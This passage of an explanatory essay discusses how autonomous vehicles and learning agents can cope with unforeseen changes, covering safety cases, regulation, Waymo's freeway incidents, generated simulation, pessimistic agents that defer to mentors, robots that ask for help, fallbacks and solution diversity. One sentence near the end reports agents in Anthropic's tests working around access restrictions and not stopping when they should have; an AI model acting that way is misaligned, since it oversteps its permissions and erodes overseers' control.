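Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the terms in industry standards still emphasise specifically identified hazards and assume that a person is supervising the vehicle. This matters because a driver does much more than steer. Koopman (2024) notes in slides from the same year that without a driver, nobody is left to handle surprises, keep the vehicle within its operating limits, or interpret a rule sensibly when it doesn't quite fit.

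UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. The delivery firm might claim that its robot won't hit people on shared paths, partly because it correctly predicts how fast they move. Its evidence for those predictions would be tests with people walking and running. Writing out the argument makes it easier to see the assumption that everyone moves at walking or running speed. A reviewer who rides a Onewheel may notice that riders can go faster than that. If nobody notices, the safety case can still be wrong even though it is complete and well supported by evidence.

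Monitoring after release is meant to catch such errors. The firm could track how often the robot's speed predictions miss by a wide margin, and reopen the safety case if the figure rises. Such misses are far more common than injuries, so they give an earlier warning. But the log has to contain them. Dietterich describes a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that it kept the required two metres from everyone, so it registers no problem. To detect that near miss, the software has to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

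### What the rules require

Regulators mostly ask companies to handle what they could have foreseen. UN Regulation 157, which has covered cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention since 2021, requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The UN's vehicle forum planned to follow it in 2026 with a general regulation for automated driving, based on safety cases, audits of companies' safety management, and monitoring in service. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a vehicle to handle the reasonably foreseeable critical situations in its operational design domain, and require manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences afterwards.

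Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a better test for unforeseen events, because a careful driver is expected to cope with something strange whether or not anyone predicted it, but it is harder to apply in advance. The Act provides for continued monitoring and for inspectors to investigate incidents, but the government did not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027.

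The United States does not generally require federal approval of automated driving before release. Companies certify that their vehicles meet existing standards, report crashes to NHTSA, and may face a recall. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that the regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies developing the technology. States decide who may operate on their roads, and California has used that power against Waymo twice in 2026. As Sataua reports, the state restricted Waymo's freeway service in May after cars entered construction zones. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure near Burlingame, and six days later the Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard" and barred it. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it has paused driverless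 freeway rides nationwide. To resume them in California, it must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

Roadworks are among the most foreseeable conditions on a road, yet the first correction failed. For an unforeseen change, this kind of regulation can only limit how long the harm continues.

### Can a generator supply the missing scenes?

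In the 2018 talk, Koopman warned on a slide that simulation "only tests things you have thought of!" Generative models have weakened that objection. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a *world model*, a network that generates artificial scenes as its cars' cameras and laser sensors would record them. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos, which lets Waymo simulate situations its fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

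Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road layout and the other traffic, or changing what the car does. With the last method, they can replay a real drive and ask what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with laser data.

Generating test scenes from text prompts helps engineers test rare combinations. They can test snow on palm trees without waiting for it to happen, and the prompt "flooded street" may produce a scene with a floating sofa that the prompt didn't mention. The tests can therefore include some things that no individual engineer thought of. If the scene is realistic, a failure in it is useful because it gives engineers something to investigate.

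Passing a test in a generated scene is weaker evidence of safety. Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely the generated sensor data match real recordings of rare events, and there would be few recordings of a tornado to compare. Generated scenes also don't show how often such events occur on real roads. The 3/*n* formula requires miles sampled from real driving, so a million simulated miles among elephants can't be used in it. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, Koopman guesses that generated data will help with some combinations but won't be sufficient, because the generator is itself a statistical model of its training data.

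The generator can therefore produce situations beyond those the engineers would imagine, but its range is limited in the same way as theirs. It could hardly have generated a Onewheel before anybody had filmed one. It also generates only what sensors would register. It can show a cyclist approaching on a shared path but not whether the council changed the give-way rule last night, so someone still has to specify the correct action for the simulator. Even a perfect image of a dark traffic signal would not have revealed the queue for remote staff in San Francisco.

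## How can a system be designed for changes nobody can foresee?

Lehman and colleagues describe an agent that must decide which mushrooms to eat. In training, a neural network learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps, which were enough to separate the two. Then the agent finds a species it has never encountered, with a cap much like those of edible mushrooms. The network generalises from its training examples and classes the mushroom as food. A sensible forager would leave it alone, because skipping a meal does little harm and eating the mushroom could be fatal.

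Measuring the network's uncertainty may not prevent the mistake, because the mushroom's cap looks ordinary. Even when a system detects something new, the right response depends on the situation. An agent can leave an unfamiliar mushroom alone, but a car travelling at 40 mph still has to deal with the road.

Still, the forager's caution works even if nobody predicted the new species. Designers can build similar caution into a system by having it plan for the worst plausible case, ask for help, keep something in reserve, or maintain several different solutions.

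### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious agent with a large collection of world models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. The agent updates the models' probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected result under any of these models, and picks the plan with the highest score.

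Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a model in which the new mushroom is edible, and 10 per cent to one in which it is deadly. On a scale from 0 to 1, eating the mushroom and surviving is worth 0.6, not eating it is worth 0.5, and death is worth 0. Eating is worth 0.54 on average, so an ordinary agent eats the mushroom. With β at 0.8, the pessimistic agent eats it too, because the first model's probability exceeds β and the agent considers only that model. With β at 0.95, it must consider both models. The worst-case value of eating is then 0, so it doesn't eat the mushroom.

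An agent like this would never find out that the mushroom was edible. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one of its world models and one of its models of the mentor, drawing more likely models more often. It then calculates the value of the mentor's choices in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if all its own plans have a worst-case value of zero.

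Suppose that in the mushroom example the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor would eat. The agent then defers about 4.5 per cent of the time. If it eats on the mentor's instruction and survives, it can rule out the deadly model.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened in the agent's history. For any such event, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most:

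(1 − β) / *w*

Here *w* is the starting probability of a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until then, it predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can lower its probability relative to the truth's. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers to the mentor. If *w* is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 to guarantee a risk of no more than 1 per cent.

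The designers don't need to have thought of the event. Cohen and Hutter summarise the result as "pessimists respect precedent". But the theorem assumes, as Solomonoff's guarantee did, that the true world is among the agent's models. It also assumes that a program with limited computing power could recognise the event from the agent's observations and actions. The changed give-way rule doesn't meet this second assumption, because driving past a cyclist looks the same in the robot's records before and after the council's decision.

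The theorem applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. For example, a sufficiently pessimistic delivery robot would probably not take its first ride in a lift until its mentor chose it. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its requests become rare, but they give no bound on how long this takes. Running the agent exactly is also infeasible unless its set of models is very simple.

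### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Learning theory usually allows an agent to try everything and improve on average. This doesn't suit a robot that could make a mistake it can't recover from, such as driving into a canal. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each day has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 days. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore studies the total probability of catastrophe over the agent's whole run. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't keep this probability low, because any action it hasn't tried could be very good or disastrous.

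Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable, the agent's requests become rarer, and its risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the planned length of the run grows.

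This result assumes *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then searches its record of earlier requests for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If the match is close enough, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

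Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Both the number of requests and the total reward lost relative to the mentor grow more slowly than time, at a rate of about:

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

*T* is the number of steps, and *n* is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 requests if *n* is 1, 530,000 if *n* is 10, and 930,000 if *n* is 100. A robot with a camera needs far more than 100 quantities, so this bound would allow it to make a request at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though starting it with existing data could reduce requests considerably.

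The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity, which is hard to provide. A robot that classes the Onewheel rider as similar to a pedestrian, for example, won't ask for help. In a medical example that Plaut and colleagues discuss, the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. They rightly reply that a good description of the images would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as dissimilar, but that description has to reflect a difference that people may not yet know about. The mentor's policy must also stay fixed. If the give-way rule changed, the mentor's old answers about cyclists would mislead the robot.

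### Robots that know when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a more practical system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps for a robot, the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model rates its confidence in each. KnowNo then uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to decide which options are plausible.

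The method begins with a calibration set, such as 400 scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. To succeed 85 per cent of the time, KnowNo sets a confidence threshold that the correct option reaches in about 85 per cent of these scenarios, with a small adjustment for the limited sample. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one. Both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If only the plastic bowl were above it, the robot would go ahead without asking.

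In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. It completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent without help. But it asked for help on 58 per cent of the steps and at least once in 92 per cent of the trials. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot asked for help in 67 per cent of the scenarios. The statistical guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, requests for help rose to 86 per cent of scenarios in tests without the physical robot.

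KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot predicts the results of several possible movements and can conclude that none will work. The robot asks a question if the instruction is ambiguous. If it lacks the skill, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. In a task of putting a cup into one of two bins, people intervened during an average of 6 per cent of each run, compared with 10 and 16 per cent for two other methods.

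These systems can recognise some gaps in their knowledge, but their guarantees cover only scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. Yuan and colleagues calibrated their system on 80 cases and tested it on 40 from the same distribution. *ENCP* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written directions through buildings, notes that a weighted version of the method can correct for some shifts if the relative frequencies of situations before and after the shift are known. This correction can't be used for unforeseen changes, because those frequencies are unknown.

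A success rate of 85 per cent is also an average, so it doesn't measure how bad the failures are. The remaining 15 per cent could include every case in which a metal bowl goes into a microwave.

### Slowing down, stopping and keeping something spare

A driver on an unfamiliar road can prepare for unknown hazards by slowing down. With a one-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 49 metres to stop from 45 mph and 20 metres from 25 mph. Stopping 29 metres sooner helps equally whether the obstacle is a fallen tree, a sofa or an animal that the car's software can't identify.

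Stopping is riskier, as a San Francisco ambulance crew found when a stationary Waymo car blocked their way during the power cut. A fallback is most useful for unforeseen changes when it relies on fewer assumptions than normal operation. A lift's brake clamps shut when the power fails, whatever caused the failure. The Cruise car's pull-over manoeuvre, by contrast, relied on the software correctly identifying the type of collision. The delivery robot could slow down first, then stop where people can get past, and call a person only if it is still stuck. But if its brakes and radio use the same battery, one fault could disable both.

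Spare capacity also helps with problems nobody foresaw. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. The extra fuel is a small waste in normal conditions, but it gives the crew more options in many kinds of emergency. Similarly, a delivery robot with a large battery reserve can take a detour, wait for a crowd to clear, or make its way back through mud.

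Training tends to remove this kind of margin. If a robot earns reward for finishing quickly and each practice run starts afresh, training doesn't reward it for limiting wear on its motors. Lehman and colleagues point out that this wear may be negligible within one run but build up over the robot's life. Designers who want a margin therefore have to require it explicitly or reward the robot for keeping it.

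### When the whole fleet needs help

Choosing how many human helpers to keep in reserve is harder. If a firm has 1,000 delivery robots, and each needs a person's help for three minutes about once every ten hours, the firm gets 100 requests an hour, enough to keep five people busy on average. If the requests are independent and the firm employs 15 people, the chance that more than 15 robots need help at the same moment is about 7 in 100,000.

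Then the city repaints its pavements overnight, and 400 robots request help in the same minute. The 15 employees can handle 300 requests an hour, but the other 600 robots still send 60 an hour, so the backlog takes about an hour and 40 minutes to clear. The firm would need 200 people to clear it within six minutes, though a normal day's requests would keep only about five of them busy.

The theorems on asking for help don't rule this out, because they only limit how many requests a single agent makes over a long period. Robots with the same software and similar experience will tend to find the same things unfamiliar, so a change that affects all of them makes them ask at the same time. Lehman and colleagues raise the same problem for self-driving cars that all meet the same rare weather. In a separate discussion of risk models, they attribute the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 partly to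 the false assumption that defaults on high-risk loans couldn't become highly correlated.

Hiring more staff helps only up to a point. Robots also need something to do while they wait that is safe even when hundreds of them do it at once.

### Keeping many solutions

A fleet would be less likely to fail all at once if its robots didn't all solve problems the same way. Gabor, Belzner and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea in *Preparing for the Unexpected*, using a simulated factory where a workpiece had to visit five types of workstation in order. There were five stations of each type, giving 3,125 possible routes. They used a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate routes, combines and alters them, and favours the shorter ones.

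The candidate routes in such a population tend to become very similar. If they all pass through one station and it breaks down, the algorithm has no good alternative ready. Halfway through each run, the researchers changed which stations were out of reach without warning. When they also made the algorithm favour routes that differed from each other, its performance dropped much less on average after the change.

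Keeping different routes takes computing effort that could go into finding a slightly shorter one. Gabor and colleagues argue that many factories need only a good enough route, so the effort is better used on alternatives. The method can't help if a change makes every route bad, and they don't consider such changes.

Lehman and colleagues make a much broader case for diversity. They call the usual approach in machine learning *anticipate-and-train*, in which developers collect problems, add others they can imagine, train one policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. The alternative is *diversify-and-filter*, in which a process continually produces different solutions and later events eliminate those that fail. Science and competitive markets largely work this way, but the paper's main example is biological evolution. Zebra mussels, for instance, reached the North American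 Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast water in the late 1980s. They spread rapidly and clogged water pipes, although they had not evolved in that environment.

Lehman and colleagues attribute this robustness to four mechanisms:

- **Persistence over time.** A lineage dies out if it can't survive and reproduce, and the test never ends. Trilobites lasted more than 200 million years before they went extinct.
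- **Continual diversification.** Evolution keeps producing different ways of living, which amount to bets on what the future will be like. When conditions change, some of these bets may pay off.
- **New problems from other organisms.** When one species adapts, it changes the environment of others. More efficient early fish, for example, helped to drive the trilobites into decline.
- **An open-ended range of designs.** Evolution can change bodies, brains and even the way animals learn, whereas engineers usually fix the learning algorithm before training starts.

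They don't recommend switching to ordinary evolutionary algorithms, because most of these quickly converge on similar solutions, as the factory routes did. Their suggestions include training many different policies on normal tasks and then discarding those that fail in unusual test scenarios. They also suggest training competing language models on data in the order people produced it, so that each model has to cope with a changing culture.

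### Is evolution a good model for machines?

In evolution, the variants that can cope with a change survive and the others die. A city can't select delivery robots this way, because it would have to let some of them run people over. Evolution can also preserve a lineage while many of its members die, but a pedestrian needs the particular robot on the pavement to be safe.

Engineers can do the filtering in simulation instead, but then a person or program has to write the tests. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that training on scenarios generated by a language model is still anticipate-and-train. Engineers can also feed a live robot's sensor data to several candidate policies while only an established policy controls the motors. This exposes the candidates to real surprises without letting them harm anyone, but it can't show what would have happened if one of them had been in control.

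Another problem is that we choose examples after seeing which ones succeeded. The zebra mussel is famous because it survived, and the ships surely carried other organisms that died. If 1,000 strategies each have an even chance of surviving any given shock, about one will remain after ten shocks. Despite its impressive record, its chance of surviving the next shock is still only a half.

Filtering does select for robustness if some strategies are more robust than others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each shock and the rest have a 50 per cent chance. After ten shocks, on average about 3.5 of the robust strategies will remain, along with about one of the others that survived by luck. Survival is then good evidence of robustness, as Lehman and colleagues argue, but only for future shocks that require the same strengths as past ones. Trilobites, for example,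 had survived for a long time but still succumbed to a new kind of competitor.

The most important objection for current AI is that larger models and more data may be enough. Lehman and colleagues doubted this in January 2025, though they called the failures of existing models a moving target. Some of their evidence has since weakened. They cited puzzles from the ARC benchmark as an example of new skills that were hard for language models to learn, but GPT-6 Astra has now mastered the unfamiliar games in the benchmark's latest version. They also thought it very ambitious to expect a car trained only in the United States to drive in Britain. Wayve's system went the other way, from Britain to the United States, although it needed some American data to drive as well as it did in Britain.

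Even the mushroom example is less convincing for a large language model. A network given only cap sizes has no basis for caution, but a language model's training text almost certainly includes many warnings against eating mushrooms you can't identify, so it can learn caution from ordinary data. Lehman and colleagues allow for this, but reply that a model can also reason without taking unknown possibilities seriously. The agents that worked around access restrictions in Anthropic's tests support that reply, since they could solve their immediate problem but didn't stop when they should have.

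Evolution made many animals cautious. Lehman and colleagues note that mice have a general fear of open spaces, and that mammals' fear responses tend to favour false alarms over missed threats. Engineers can build this bias into a system without using evolution to produce it.

### What caution costs on an ordinary day

Designers have to trade caution against useful work, just as a mouse that runs from every shadow has less time to eat. The delivery firm can put rough figures on some of its options. All the figures in this table are invented except KnowNo's.

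| Measure | Cost when nothing unusual happens | When it helps after an unforeseen change |
|---|---|---|
| Wider training | More data and computing before release | The change resembles something in training |
| Pessimistic planning | Heavy computation, and missed chances to try harmless new things | The true world is among the models |
| Calibrated requests | KnowNo's sorting robot asked on 58 per cent of steps | The robot finds the case ambiguous and the person knows the answer |
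| Travel times 20 per cent longer | About 13 per cent fewer deliveries, if travel takes up three quarters of each job | Extra time or distance is useful |
| Battery reserve of 30 per cent instead of 10 | 22 per cent less range per charge | The robot can use the extra energy to get out of trouble |
| 200 helpers instead of 15 | 185 more salaries | The robots can reach the helpers, and the helpers understand the problem |
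| A second, different policy on half the robots | Three failed deliveries per hundred instead of two, and a second program to maintain | The change doesn't defeat both policies |

The firm pays these costs every day, while the benefit may never come. It can't calculate the best amount of caution, because nobody has a reliable probability for an unforeseen disaster. But it can work out how likely a disaster would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. If driving more slowly costs £1 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing £100 million, it breaks even when such disasters would otherwise happen once a century. The managers then only need to judge whether the real rate is likely to be higher than that. Their judgement is still a guess, and the method works less well when the loss is somebody's life.

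Measures that also help with ordinary problems are easier to justify. A larger battery reserve keeps robots running on cold mornings and during road closures, so the firm recovers part of the cost even if nothing unforeseen happens. The 185 extra helpers would mostly wait for an emergency, so they would be an obvious choice to cut the next time the firm reduces its budget.
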